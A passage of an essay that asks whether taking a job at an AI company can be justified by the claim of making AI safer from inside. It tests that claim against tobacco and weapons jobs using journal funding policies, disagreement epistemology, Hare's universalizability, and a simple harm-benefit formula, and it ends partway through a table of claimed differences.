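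He also thought that safety researchers would lose a lot by turning against the companies, which fund safety teams and give them access to the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but a conflict might lead them to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. And the companies might agree to common rules on publishing dangerous results, or help draft regulations that slowed everyone down.

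Jeffrey Heninger gives a different explanation in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander published by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI's likely effects. He says that people who build AI and people who try to make it safe both hope for a technological utopia, and both think the best tool for reaching it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They mainly disagree about how hard it will be to make AGI share human values. Oil companies and environmentalists don't agree about fossil fuels in this way.

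Heninger describes three groups of environmentalists. Some want a smaller economy that uses less energy. Others want plenty of energy from different sources, such as solar or nuclear power. A third group expects society to keep using fossil fuels and tries to make them cleaner, for example by removing sulphur from coal emissions or building pipelines that are less likely to spill. He thinks AI safety researchers are like this third group, so it doesn't surprise him that their work often makes AI more capable, or that they regularly join and even found AI companies.

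Heninger's comparison suggests that an AI safety researcher is more like an engineer who stops oil pipelines from leaking than like Greenpeace or a cigarette company's publicity department. Plenty of people who would never work for an oil company are glad that someone does that engineer's job. But Heninger isn't defending the arrangement. He would like to see more people work directly on curing diseases, extending life or producing abundant energy, and refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable. He likens them to the supporters of solar and nuclear power.

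### Which jobs to take

Even if some safety-minded people should work at AI companies, it doesn't follow that most jobs there are worth taking. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the careers organisation substantially updated in 2024, sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated" and gives different advice for different roles. It suggests considering jobs aimed directly at the largest risks:

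- technical research on making AI safe
- some research and advocacy on how to govern AI
- designing company policies for releasing new systems safely
- information security, such as preventing the theft of a model

One argument is that a person working on safety at an AI company can reduce risk even if the company makes the world more dangerous overall. She may also do better work there than outside, because she has access to stronger models, more computing power and more information.

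Most other jobs mainly help the company succeed and speed up the technology. These include research on more powerful models, sales, marketing, fundraising and human resources. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding such roles unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to be enthusiastic about its success. It guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft is useful at any company, but that the value of a communications job depends heavily on whether the company is responsible.

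The advice relies little on the argument that someone else would do the job anyway, because the companies' high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talented people. An applicant following it has to show that her own work would reduce the risk, and can't defend a sales job by saying that a careless person would otherwise take it.

80,000 Hours is also wary of people who plan to do some harm now to do more good later. One adviser it surveyed pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more person would increase work on AI capabilities by about 1/6,000. The adviser thought what that person learned could benefit safety much more. 80,000 Hours finds some merit in this argument but worries that people can use it to justify unethical actions. It recommends that people considering such work try hard to gain the same experience elsewhere.

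Anyone who takes a job should keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit. She should also watch for changes in her role, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other work to people who applied for safety jobs.

The organisation has become more cautious over time. The earlier version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said that many roles had high potential to reduce risk, and the current version says that some do. The current version also describes events at OpenAI that cast doubt on its priorities, including the departure in 2024 of senior safety staff whose team had reportedly not received the computing power the company had promised it. (80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder.)

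### The differences they claim

Between them, these writers make four claims about AI that could justify judging an AI worker differently from a tobacco or weapons worker:

1. AI's benefits could be enormous. Karnofsky thinks they are more or less assured if humanity avoids the dangers, and Carlsmith thinks humanity will eventually need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come close to its full potential.
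2. Others will build it anyway, even if everyone who fears it stays away.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, and some of the research needs access to the most advanced systems, which the companies control.
4. A leading company can influence what other companies and governments do, by developing safety measures that competitors copy, sharing evidence of danger and helping to shape regulation.

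## The case that the test proves little

The symmetry test faces four main objections. One is that people can't listen to a tobacco company's argument without hostility, and another is that it shouldn't matter who makes an argument. A failed test also doesn't show which of the two verdicts is wrong, and people know their own intentions better than a rival's.

### Hostility to tobacco

Most people made up their minds about cigarettes long before they thought about AI. A listener may reject the safer-from-inside argument from a cigarette chemist even if every premise is true, because of the gut reaction that Abdalla and Abdalla set out to provoke. In *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology*, the Japan Epidemiological Association wrote that journals with bans on tobacco-funded research accept that the decision has an element of social justice that people wouldn't regard as scientific.

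But hostility usually has reasons, and a listener can examine them one at a time. In *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010), the editors of the medical journal PLoS Medicine announced that they would no longer consider research supported by tobacco companies, and explained why. They wrote that half of all smokers die of tobacco use and that cigarettes have no possible health benefit. They added that the industry had denied the harm, marketed to young people and hired front groups to make its work look credible. The points about death and benefit are facts about cigarettes, so a listener who relies on them has found a difference between the products and can ask whether it matters to the argument. The point about conduct applies to any company with a similar record. If she strikes out every reason that doesn't bear on the argument and still feels hostile, she should give the remaining hostility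 little weight.

She can also try a less hated speaker, such as a researcher at a drug company that has hidden bad trial results. If she objects to him as well, tobacco's reputation can't be the whole explanation.

### Arguments and promises

An argument is as good as its premises, whoever states it. If someone careless would otherwise take a job, that is just as true when a cigarette chemist says it. On this view, a listener whose verdict changes with the speaker has made a logical mistake.

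Rodu (2022), in *An editor invited me to submit a commentary, then he rejected it*, defends a similar principle for science. Brad Rodu holds a university chair in tobacco harm reduction, the study of less dangerous ways to use nicotine. The editor who rejected his commentary also criticised him by name in an editorial. Rodu replied that journals should welcome honest criticism regardless of its source, and that he had found many errors in tobacco research that reviewers had missed. He is right about criticism of that kind, because anyone can redo a published calculation that he says is wrong.

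The same editor had also written that peer review won't help if the data can't be trusted, which Rodu called a perplexing admission. The editor's remark points to a different kind of claim, which philosophers call testimony, that rests on the speaker's word. A reader who can't repeat a study has to decide whether to believe the people who ran it, and who they are matters to that decision.

Outsiders can check part of the safer-from-inside argument. They can find out whether several companies are building similar AI systems, which bears on whether someone will build the product anyway. They can't check "I will resist commercial pressure" in the same way, because it is the speaker's forecast about herself. A bank has the same difficulty when a borrower promises to repay a loan, so it looks at the borrower's income and credit history as evidence of whether the borrower will keep the promise.

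A listener can judge an AI researcher by what she did when caution required a sacrifice, much as a lender judges a borrower by credit history. She may have delayed a popular product or lost a promotion after objecting to one. Her incentives matter too, including how much of her savings is in company shares. If two speakers differ in these respects, a listener can reasonably believe one and doubt the other, but has no reason to do so if they don't differ.

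### Why some journals refuse tobacco papers

A scientific paper is partly argument and partly testimony. Readers can follow the reasoning, but they usually have to trust that the researchers collected the data as described and didn't leave out results they disliked. Medical editors have disagreed since the 1990s about how much to trust researchers funded by tobacco companies.

The American Thoracic Society's journals stopped accepting tobacco-funded research in 1995. Roberts and Smith (1996), in *Publishing research supported by the tobacco industry*, called that decision antiscientific. Writing in the BMJ, a British medical journal, they said it was better to print the funding source beside the paper and let doctors judge the work for themselves. The BMJ still held this position in 2003, when its editor defended publishing a tobacco-funded study on the grounds that the journal, though passionately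 against tobacco, was also passionately in favour of debate.

PLoS Medicine stopped publishing research funded by the tobacco industry in 2010, and the BMJ and three related journals followed in 2013. Godlee, Malone and colleagues (2014), in *Journal policy on research funded by the tobacco industry*, explained why the BMJ's editors no longer thought disclosure was enough. Funding can influence results, and the resulting bias or misconduct is often impossible to detect. A doctor who learns that a tobacco company paid for a study knows it may be wrong, but not what to correct. Internal documents also showed that the industry had spent decades using research to create doubt about the dangers of smoking. One of the PLoS Medicine editors had argued for the BMJ's earlier position, but changed his mind as this kind of evidence accumulated.

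Study results vary with who pays for them. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Of the studies by researchers with no financial conflict of interest, 95.1 per cent found potential harm, compared with 7.7 per cent of those the tobacco industry funded. A gap that large is a good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't by itself show which group was closer to the truth.

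In *Coping with the Conflict-of-Interest Pandemic by Listening to and Doubting Everyone* (2015), public health researcher Lynn Kozlowski objects to the bans on some funders. He thinks they could hide informative patterns, such as two camps reliably reaching opposite results. He also thinks money is only one source of bias. Scientists defend their earlier positions and their colleagues' views, and some distort evidence for causes they consider righteous.

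Kozlowski's alternative comes from the American critic H. L. Mencken. When Mencken met a new idea, he asked what would happen to its proponent for announcing the exact opposite. If the person would lose something valuable, Mencken listened "with one ear only". Kozlowski suggests listening to everyone this way, oneself included. He still accepts that some conflicts of interest, such as who employs a researcher, probably justify believing some people much less than others.

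An AI researcher who announced that her work did more harm than good might lose her salary, her shares and some of her friends. A campaigner against AI companies who announced that their safety teams were saving the world would lose a lot too. Mencken's question gives a reason to discount what both of them say. The researcher should also discount what she tells herself, because if she would feel obliged to resign after changing her mind, she has as much to lose by changing it in private as in public.

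A ban can also catch research that nobody has found fault with. The editors of PLOS ONE attached an *Expression of Concern* (2023) to a study that used tongue pressure to predict which stroke patients would get pneumonia, because the foundation behind the study had received money from the tobacco industry. They identified no problem with the data. Editors may need a blunt rule like this because they can't investigate every author. A person weighing one researcher's reasons for taking a job can look at that researcher's record instead.

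### Which verdict to give up

Richard Smith, who edited the BMJ when it decided to publish tobacco-funded research, put a symmetry test to his successors. In a 2013 letter titled *Arguments against publishing tobacco funded research also apply to drug industry*, he wrote that they had justified their ban by arguing that tobacco research was corrupt and that the companies published it to advance their commercial aims, whatever harm they did. Smith thought both arguments applied equally to drug companies, and that there was probably more evidence of drug companies' misconduct. He asked whether the editors would now ban drug company research too, and if not, why not. Since medical journals depend heavily on drug companies' money, he said he would look out for sophistry in the answers.

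PLoS Medicine's editors had already offered a partial answer, that drugs can improve health and cigarettes can't. This explains how a drug company's research could have a medical purpose, but not why anyone should trust the results, because a company with a useful product also gains by exaggerating how useful it is. The editorial that announced the ban contained an example, a review of nicotine replacement trials in which 51 per cent of the industry-funded trials reported a significant effect on quitting, compared with 22 per cent of the others.

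Smith's question exposes a conflict, but editors could resolve it either by banning drug company research or by publishing tobacco research again. Some have extended the bans to other industries. According to BMJ Group (2025), the BMJ stopped accepting research funded by fossil fuel companies in November 2024. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, want governments to apply what they learned from tobacco to alcohol, gambling and ultra-processed food. Under *The New International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health (IJERPH) Policy* (2018), however, the journal refuses tobacco money but only asks authors to disclose funding from drug and e-cigarette companies. In a check of 40 leading medical journals described in BMJ Group's *Tobacco policy*, only 8 refused tobacco-funded studies.

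Someone who accepts the safer-from-inside argument from an AI researcher but rejects it from a cigarette chemist, and finds no relevant difference between them, can either reject it from both or accept it from both. She may conclude that the chemist was right and her disgust was mistaken. Tobacco kills so many people that chemists who could cut the death toll by 1 per cent would save over 70,000 lives a year.

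It may have been, and a symmetry test can't rule that out. But discovering the conflict should still change how confident she is. Suppose she was 80 per cent sure that the AI researcher's argument was good and 90 per cent sure that the chemist's was bad, and had reached the two opinions independently. She now decides that the arguments are either both good or both bad. The chance that both are good is proportional to 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, and the chance that both are bad to 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. Her confidence in the AI researcher's argument should therefore fall from 80 per cent to about 31 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.26).

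The result depends on how much of her certainty about the chemist was justified. If she realises that hostility to tobacco inflated it, and that 60 per cent would have been more reasonable, the same calculation puts her confidence in the AI researcher's argument at about 73 per cent. She learns most from a failed test when she had good reasons for both verdicts.

### The outsider test for faith

People have already argued at length over a symmetry test for religion. John Loftus, a Christian minister who became an atheist, developed it in several books, including *The Outsider Test for Faith* (2013). He points out that people mostly adopt the religion of the culture they grew up in. Since these religions contradict one another, most must be wrong about important things. Believers already examine other religions sceptically. For example, a Christian who hears about a miracle in a Hindu village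 wants better evidence than the villagers' word. Loftus asks Christians to examine the miracles in the Bible with the same scepticism, and he thinks Christianity fails the test.

The Christian writer David Marshall replied in *How Jesus Passes the Outsider Test* (2014) that Christianity has passed the test many times, because enormous numbers of people have converted from other religions. These conversions show that outsiders can find Christianity convincing, but not that the converts examined it as sceptically as Loftus wants. Other religions have also won converts.

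The philosopher Victor Reppert, also a Christian, objected that the test proves too much. People learn many of their moral and political beliefs from their culture, and someone raised in a different tradition might even doubt that the physical world is real. If we had to defend all of these beliefs to a determined sceptic, few would survive. Reppert also asked why atheists shouldn't have to take the test. Loftus answered that atheists have no faith to test, because doubt is the reasonable starting point.

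That answer goes beyond symmetry. A Christian who believes the Bible's miracles but dismisses Hindu ones could be consistent by believing both. To get her to doubt both, Loftus needs a separate argument about how much evidence a miracle requires. Likewise, a listener who wants proof from a cigarette chemist that his presence has prevented deaths should want similar proof from an AI researcher who claims to make AI safer from inside. But symmetry doesn't determine how much proof to demand from either.

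Some believers say their own experience of God is evidence that no outsider can share. AI researchers can say something similar about their own motives.

### Knowing one's own mind

Suppose Ana works at one AI company and Ben at a competitor. Each thinks their own company is more careful, and that this justifies their own job but not the other's. Ana knows she sincerely wants to make AI safer, but she can't see into Ben's mind. She therefore thinks she has a good reason to accept "I will make it safer from inside" when she says it and reject it when he does.

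She does know something about herself that she doesn't know about Ben. But the argument works only if her presence reduces harm, and good intentions don't guarantee that. The philosophy of disagreement, which studies how people should respond when someone equally capable reaches a different conclusion, helps show how much weight she should give this private knowledge.

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, David Christensen defends a principle he calls independence. When deciding how seriously to take someone who disagrees with me, I should set aside the reasoning that led to my view on the disputed question. Otherwise I could dismiss anyone who disagrees by saying that since I am right, he must be wrong. So Ana can't use the claim that Ben works for the less careful company as a reason to discount his opinion, since that claim is what they disagree about. She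 can use other information, such as how much he knows about both companies or how well he has judged similar questions before.

She can also use what Christensen calls personal information. In one of his examples, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have equally good records, so each should think the other is about as likely to be right. In a second example, the friends still disagree after both say they have checked their answers repeatedly with paper and a calculator. An ordinary slip is now so unlikely that one of them may be joking, lying or seriously confused. Each knows he isn't joking but can't be sure about his friend, so each can reasonably stay confident in his own answer.

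Sincerity therefore matters a lot only when lying is a likely explanation of the disagreement. Suppose that in 100 disputes like theirs, Ana and Ben are each wrong 50 times, and that the person who is wrong is lying in 10 disputes and honestly mistaken in 90. Ana knows she isn't lying, so she can rule out the 5 disputes in which she would be the liar. Ben is wrong in 50 of the remaining 95, so her confidence that she is right should rise from 50 to about 53 per cent. If the person who was wrong were lying in 90 of the 100 disputes, knowing that she isn't lying would raise it to about 91 per cent.

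Honest mistakes seem much more likely here, because salaries and loyalties can bias people without their noticing. Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that makes people worse at algebra but leaves them feeling perfectly clear-headed. Feeling clear-headed would be no evidence that he had received the placebo. Ana's sense of her own sincerity is similarly poor evidence that her job hasn't biased her.

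Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines two friends judging a series of horse races without learning the official results. At the start, each considers the other an equally good judge. If one of them were entitled to be 70 per cent confident that she was right whenever they disagreed, then after enough disagreements she could conclude that she was the better judge, without ever learning who won a race. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that she should give her friend's judgments the same weight as her own. Ana would make the same mistake if she treated every argument with Ben about safety as further evidence that people at his company are careless.

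Elga's view doesn't require people to give everyone's opinion equal weight. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. Likewise, Ana needn't treat Ben as an equal if he also thinks AI can't be dangerous and safety testing is a waste of time. She has much less excuse for dismissing the rival swap if he shares her fears, reads the same research and disagrees only about whose employer is better.

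Other philosophers think that people may trust themselves more than this. Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), argues that nobody can prove their own mind is reliable without relying on it, so everyone has to begin with some trust in themselves. Because other people's minds work in similar ways, we should normally trust them too. But when someone contradicts our considered opinion, he seems to us to be mistaken, which cancels our initial reason to believe him unless we have special grounds for thinking he is better placed to know. On Foley's view, Ana can keep her opinion, but she would have to reconsider if, for example, Ben had worked at both companies.

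Ralph Wedgwood defends a different asymmetry in *The Moral Evil Demons* (2010). Ana's moral intuitions can guide her beliefs directly, but Ben's can affect her beliefs only after she has learned what his intuitions are and decided how much they count. Wedgwood concludes that people can rationally have a basic trust in their own intuitions that they don't have in other people's. This would help Ana most if she and Ben disagreed about a moral principle, such as whether someone may take part in harm to reduce it. It would help less if they disagreed about which company tests its models more thoroughly, because intuition is a poor guide to that.

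David Enoch, in *Not just a truthometer*, argues that I can't treat myself as just one more instrument for measuring the truth. I have to judge the reliability of someone who disagrees with me from my own point of view, using my own beliefs about what they have got right and wrong, and our present disagreement can be part of that evidence. So I may often trust myself somewhat more than them. One reply is that the disagreement may equally result from my own error, and then I would be counting my mistake against them. Enoch doesn't think people can simply ignore disagreement.

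*Peer Disagreement and the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2016) takes the opposite view from all three. It argues that, given the evidence that people are biased in their own favour, someone who disagrees with an apparent equal should surprisingly often be at least slightly confident that the other is right.

Even if Foley, Wedgwood or Enoch is correct, Ben has the same right to trust himself as Ana does. She may keep believing that her company is more careful, but she can't call him unreasonable merely for trusting his own judgment about his company. Her self-trust also gives no one else a reason to believe her. A legislator listening to both has no inside view of either, so she has to judge them by their records, incentives and whatever evidence they can show her.

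## How to tell a relevant difference from special pleading

Someone who judges the same argument differently depending on who makes it can always name a difference between the speakers to explain why. Whether that difference justifies the change depends on what people commit themselves to when they make a moral judgement. The English philosopher R. M. Hare spent much of his career on that question.

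### Hare's debtor

Hare called the commitment universalizability. Anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every case that resembles it in the relevant respects. Hare argued in *Freedom and reason* (1963) that this is a thesis about logic and that no substantive moral conclusion follows from it alone. It only rules out holding certain pairs of judgements together, so nobody can deduce from it whether to work for a cigarette company.

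Lemasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability* that an action is right or wrong because of its other features, so it makes no sense to say that two actions are alike in every way and then call only one of them good. Someone who judges apparently similar cases differently must therefore produce a principle that separates them, or at least admit that there is one. Otherwise she must concede that her verdicts aren't moral judgements.

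In Hare's main example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B says he ought to have A locked up, he commits himself to the principle that anyone in his position ought to do the same, and C is in his position. Since B can't sincerely agree that C should put him in prison, he has to give up the claim that he ought to imprison A, even if he does it anyway.

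C could be an imaginary creditor and the test would work just as well. Hare wanted to know what B says now, as himself, about a case in which he is the one facing prison. If we instead ask B what he would say in A's place, he can reply that he would no doubt object, but that he isn't in A's place. An AI researcher who runs an industry swap should likewise ask what she thinks today of a cigarette chemist who uses her argument. If she instead asks how things would look to her if she were the chemist, they would presumably look the way they look to him.

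The two swaps replace only the speaker, whereas Hare's example puts B in the place of the person who will suffer. The AI researcher can try this too. Suppose an explosives dealer stores his stock in the flat below hers. He tells her that if he moved out, the landlord would let the flat to another explosives dealer, probably a less careful one. She might accept this, especially if she could confirm it with the landlord. But she would probably want to inspect the flat, and she might wonder why nobody had consulted her.

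Hare considered several ways B might escape. B could say that his "ought" applies only to himself, but then he is no longer offering a moral justification. He could also decline to make any moral judgement about debtors, and Hare had no argument that would force him to. But declining doesn't help someone who judges other people freely and falls silent about himself, because he still needs a principle that separates the cases. An engineer who calls her competitors reckless but describes her own job as a personal choice has the same problem.

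B could also agree that everyone who fails to pay belongs in prison, himself included. Hare called such a person a fanatic and admitted that the argument might not move him, but hoped that vividly imagining prison would. The equivalent here is a worker who accepts the safer-from-inside argument from every cigarette chemist and bomb designer who offers it.

Hare thought B would most likely point to a fact that makes A's case different from B's own. Hare would let B count such a fact only if B would still count it in other people's cases. This rule was meant to exclude what Hare called "the attractive kinds of special pleading".

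### What if everyone did that?

The American philosopher Marcus Singer approached the subject through the everyday question "What if everyone did that?" *The Generalization Argument Defended* sets out the two premises of his generalization argument. The first is that if it would be disastrous for everyone to do something, not everyone ought to do it. The second, the generalization principle, is that if not everyone ought to do something, nobody ought to do it without adequate justification.

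*The Discussion on the Principle of Universalizability in Moral Philosophy* (Loginov, 2018) describes the conflict between Hare's and Singer's positions as one of the main topics of the debate in the 1970s and 1980s, and reports Hare's claim that generalization was useless and misleading in ethics. Singer's everyday question is awkward to apply to a job, because imagining that everyone takes it, or that no one does, doesn't settle what one engineer should do. If every engineer who feared AI joined an AI company, hardly anyone with technical knowledge would be left to advise regulators or criticise the companies from outside. If none of them joined, the companies would have no engineers who feared AI.

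The symmetry test depends only on the part of Singer's argument that is close to Hare's, that people who make an exception of themselves must justify it. It doesn't depend on Hare's later and more ambitious argument, from 1981, that anyone who prescribes rules for everybody and gives equal weight to everybody's preferences will arrive at a form of utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Richard Mervyn Hare* reports that this argument met with almost as much scepticism as attention, because it seemed implausible that merely using moral language could commit a person to such a specific theory.

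Alasdair MacIntyre objected even to the modest version. He argued that a pacifist might say, as a moral judgement, that he ought to take no part in war but can't condemn responsible people who do. MacIntyre thought Hare had built a liberal political ideal, that everyone should be judged by the same standard, into the meaning of the word "moral". Don Locke replied that a person can think someone else's choice wrong without blaming him for it.

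Whichever view of the pacifist is right, he is stricter with himself than with other people. His example may support an engineer who resigns from an AI company on principle without condemning the friends who stay, but it doesn't support special pleaders, who are more lenient with themselves.

Locke's own complaint was that universalizability risked becoming the trivial claim that cases are alike unless they are different. If a man ought to see *Hamlet* because he will enjoy it, then so should anyone else who would enjoy it, but nothing follows about people who hate the theatre. Likewise, if an engineer says she should take a job because she is unusually well suited to it, she must say the same of an equally well-suited cigarette chemist, unless some other difference matters. She can't work out which differences matter from universalizability alone.

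### Descriptions that fit one person

Elizabeth Anscombe raised this difficulty in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) against Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Kant thought lying was always wrong. Anscombe objected that it never occurred to him that someone could relevantly describe a lie as anything but just a lie, for example as a lie told in particular circumstances. She called his rule "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". She added that John Stuart Mill had likewise failed to notice that people can describe a murder or a theft as something else.

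An act can have several true descriptions, and our verdict on it may depend on which one we choose. O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, illustrates this with an example from Anscombe. A man moving his arm up and down is also pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people in a villa and killing a group of war criminals. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who spends an afternoon correcting a fault in a model might also be making the model good enough to sell, helping her employer overtake a competitor and paying her mortgage. Her work would then fall under both a rule that permits people to correct faults in dangerous products and a rule against helping anyone win a race to build them.

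Anscombe's point extends to true descriptions so narrow that they fit only one person. Suppose the engineer proposes that people may work on a dangerous product if they have a doctorate in physics, play the cello, once ran a food bank and joined their employer in a leap year. Her rule names no one, but she may be the only person who qualifies.

Hare's distinction between universal and general rules helps to explain what has gone wrong. A rule is universal if it refers to no individual, and it is more general the wider the class of people or actions it covers. "Always give true evidence on oath" is as universal as "Always tell the truth", but less general. The cello rule is universal but hardly general at all. Yet narrowness isn't a fault in itself. The rule that trained surgeons may cut people open is a good one, though it leaves out nearly everyone.

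The cello rule fails because the engineer doesn't believe it. A designer of nerve gas might also have the doctorate, the cello, the food bank and the leap year. If the engineer objects to his job, none of those facts explains why she approves of her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a man who wants a rule that lets him lie to someone but doesn't let that person lie to him. He can always find some general feature that separates the two of them, but he is unlikely to succeed, because he couldn't sincerely choose his rules by it.

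An employee might say that her job is acceptable because her company's founders left a competitor over safety, and because the company publishes its research and has a large safety team. Any of these could matter. To find out which ones matter to her, she can imagine the company without each in turn. If she would still approve of the job had the founders come from a bank, their history isn't one of her reasons. If she would stop approving on learning that the safety team had no say over releases, she cares about the team's influence rather than its size, and should give that as her reason.

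O'Neill thinks that Anscombe's problem affects nearly every approach to ethics, including the Aristotelian ones that Anscombe preferred to Kant's, because they judge actions under some description. She discusses a solution from Barbara Herman, who thinks that people learn "rules of moral salience" as children. These rules alert people to features of a situation that need moral attention, but don't settle what anyone ought to do. O'Neill asks where the rules come from and what justifies them.

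Her question matters for people who spend years in one industry. If an engineer's colleagues talk constantly about safety tests and never about sales, she may come to see the tests as the morally important part of her work. A journalist or someone living next to the company's data centre might mention the sales first. She doesn't have to accept their description, but she should test her rule against it before settling on her own description.

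Moral particularists deny that moral judgement depends on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes the view they oppose, that being consistent means applying the same principle to similar cases. A particularist could refuse to turn the difference she sees between two cases into a rule. But if she approves of the AI researcher and not the chemist, she can still tell us which feature distinguishes them for her, and we can look for a third case with the same feature.

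### Five checks

Someone who claims that a difference justifies her verdict can put it through five checks:

1. She can state it without names.
2. She accepts it when it favours an opponent.
3. She didn't invent it after reaching the verdict.
4. Outsiders can verify it.
5. It is large enough to change the result.

The first two checks come from Hare's argument. If a person can't state the difference without naming herself or her employer, she has no reason that could apply to anyone else. If she can state it but ignores it when an opponent has the same advantage, it isn't really her reason. A claim that fails either check is special pleading.

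The timing matters because there are so many differences to choose from. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug has failed and they search the results for a group of patients it helped. Suppose the drug is useless and they examine 20 separate groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one will show a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64 per cent. That is why researchers write down in advance which groups they will examine.

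A person running the symmetry test records her verdict before she names the difference, but she can ask whether she had relied on that difference before she needed it to defend her verdict. For example, she may have mentioned it in an old email or turned down another employer because of it. If it occurred to her only when somebody made the tobacco comparison, it could still be a good reason, but she should treat it as a guess and test it on a case she hasn't judged yet.

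A difference that outsiders can't verify may still be real, but they can't use it to choose between two speakers who both claim it.

A difference can pass all of these checks and still be too small to matter. A filter that removed 1 per cent of the tar from a cigarette would be a real improvement, and outsiders could measure it, but it would do little to justify a career spent selling cigarettes. To judge whether a difference is large enough, we need to compare it with the harm that the worker adds.

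### A worked example

Let *H* be the harm that a product does and *B* its benefit, measured in the same units. Let *a* be the share of both that the worker adds, and *s* the share of the harm that she removes. Each share compares her with whoever would otherwise have the job. The net effect of her taking the job is then

*aB* + *sH* − *aH*

which is the benefit she adds, plus the harm she removes, minus the harm she adds.

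Suppose *H* is 100, *a* is 1 per cent and *s* is 0.5 per cent. The worker adds 1 unit of harm and removes half a unit. If *B* is 10, she adds 0.1 units of benefit, so the net effect is 0.1 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.4, and the world would be better off if her replacement had the job. If she does equally careful work in an industry where *B* is 60, she adds 0.6 units of benefit, so the net effect is 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = +0.1, and she does a little good.

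The break-even point is *B* = *H*(1 − *s*/*a*), which is 50 with these numbers. If she removes at least as much harm as she adds (*s* ≥ *a*), the product doesn't need to have any benefit. If she removes none, the product has to do more good than harm, and then she hardly needs the safer-from-inside argument.

Swapping in another industry mainly changes *H* and *B* in the formula, while swapping in a rival lab mainly changes *a* and *s*. So an AI researcher who accepts the argument from herself but not from a rival lab's researcher usually has to claim that she removes more harm than he does, or adds less.

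Larger stakes don't help her. Suppose AI matters a thousand times more than some other product, for good and for ill. Both *H* and *B* are then a thousand times larger, and so is the net effect:

*a*(1,000*B*) + *s*(1,000*H*) − *a*(1,000*H*) = 1,000(*aB* + *sH* − *aH*)

The job that had a net effect of −0.4 now has one of −400, and the job with +0.1 now has +100. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign. High stakes make a good job more valuable and a bad one more damaging, but they aren't evidence of which kind a job is. If only the harm grows, the net effect gets worse. With *H* at 1,000 and *B* still at 60, it falls from +0.1 to −4.4.

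Stakes do matter when she compares the job with a different career. If she could do 5 units of good as a nurse, a job that does 0.1 units isn't worth taking, but one that does 100 is. High stakes favor the job only if it does some good, and if her alternative is campaigning for AI regulation, they multiply the value of that too.

### Benefits that would have come anyway

Defenders of AI work often claim both that AI will bring enormous benefits and that others will build it anyway. These claims weaken each other. If others will build it, the benefits will come even if a particular worker stays out, only later, so she can take credit just for making them come sooner.

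Suppose the 60 units of benefit arrive evenly over 30 years, or 2 units a year, and that without her company's work the world would get the same benefits one year later. *B* is now the value of having them a year sooner, which is 2 units instead of 60. She contributes 1 per cent of that, or 0.02 units, equivalent to getting the benefits about four days earlier. The net effect of her job falls from +0.1 to 0.02 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.48.

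She can fairly reply that if the benefits are coming anyway, the harm is too. Her work then adds only the extra harm of having the product sooner, for example because researchers have less time to make it safe. If this extra harm is 20 units, she adds 1 per cent of it, or 0.2. But if her safety work reduces the harm whenever the product arrives, she still removes 0.5 per cent of the full 100 units. The net effect is now 0.02 + 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.32, which is better than where she started.

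At best for her, inevitability reduces the harm she adds but leaves most of the harm for her to remove. But inevitability also applies to her safety work. If somebody else would have found the same fault a few months later, she gets credit only for finding it sooner, and *s* shrinks as well. With the other numbers unchanged, the job does more harm than good once *s* falls below 0.18 per cent.

The formula simplifies by giving the worker the same share of the benefit and the harm, which fits someone who speeds up the whole product. A person who works only on medical uses might add more to the benefit than to the harm, but she should put that claimed difference through the checks too. The formula also counts only consequences, so people who think it is wrong to shoot the victim before the hitman does won't accept +0.1, or even +100, as a justification.

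### Ten claimed differences

The table applies the checks to ten claims people make to distinguish an AI job from a tobacco or weapons job, or their own AI job from a competitor's. The first column states each claim as a rule without names, so every claim already passes that check.

| A person may take the job if... | An opponent who can say the same | A sign that it came before the verdict | Can outsiders verify it? | Can it change the result? |
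|---|---|---|---|---|
| the product has large benefits | A rival AI company or a drug maker | She has turned down work on a useless product | Present benefits, yes; future ones are forecasts | Yes, if the benefits wouldn't come anyway |
| the stakes are unusually large | A designer of nuclear weapons | She has asked for more caution elsewhere when stakes were high | Partly | No, not alone |
| the worst harm hasn't begun | Any rival, and the first cigarette makers | She has said what would count as its beginning | Partly; the start may be hard to spot | Only if early work prevents more |
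| others will make it anyway | Nearly everyone, including arms dealers | She found out who else was making it before she applied | Partly, by counting the other makers | Yes, but it shrinks her credit too |
| careful work can remove the danger | A chemist who believes in safer cigarettes | She has said which result would prove her wrong | Partly, by testing the safeguards | Yes, if she speeds up the solution |
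| outsiders have binding power over the company | A weapons firm under strict export controls | She has refused an employer without such limits | Yes, from laws and contracts | Yes, mostly by reducing *H* |
| she has the power to stop a release | A safety officer at a missile factory | She asked for it before accepting the offer | Yes, if her authority is written down | Yes, if she would use it and her replacement wouldn't |
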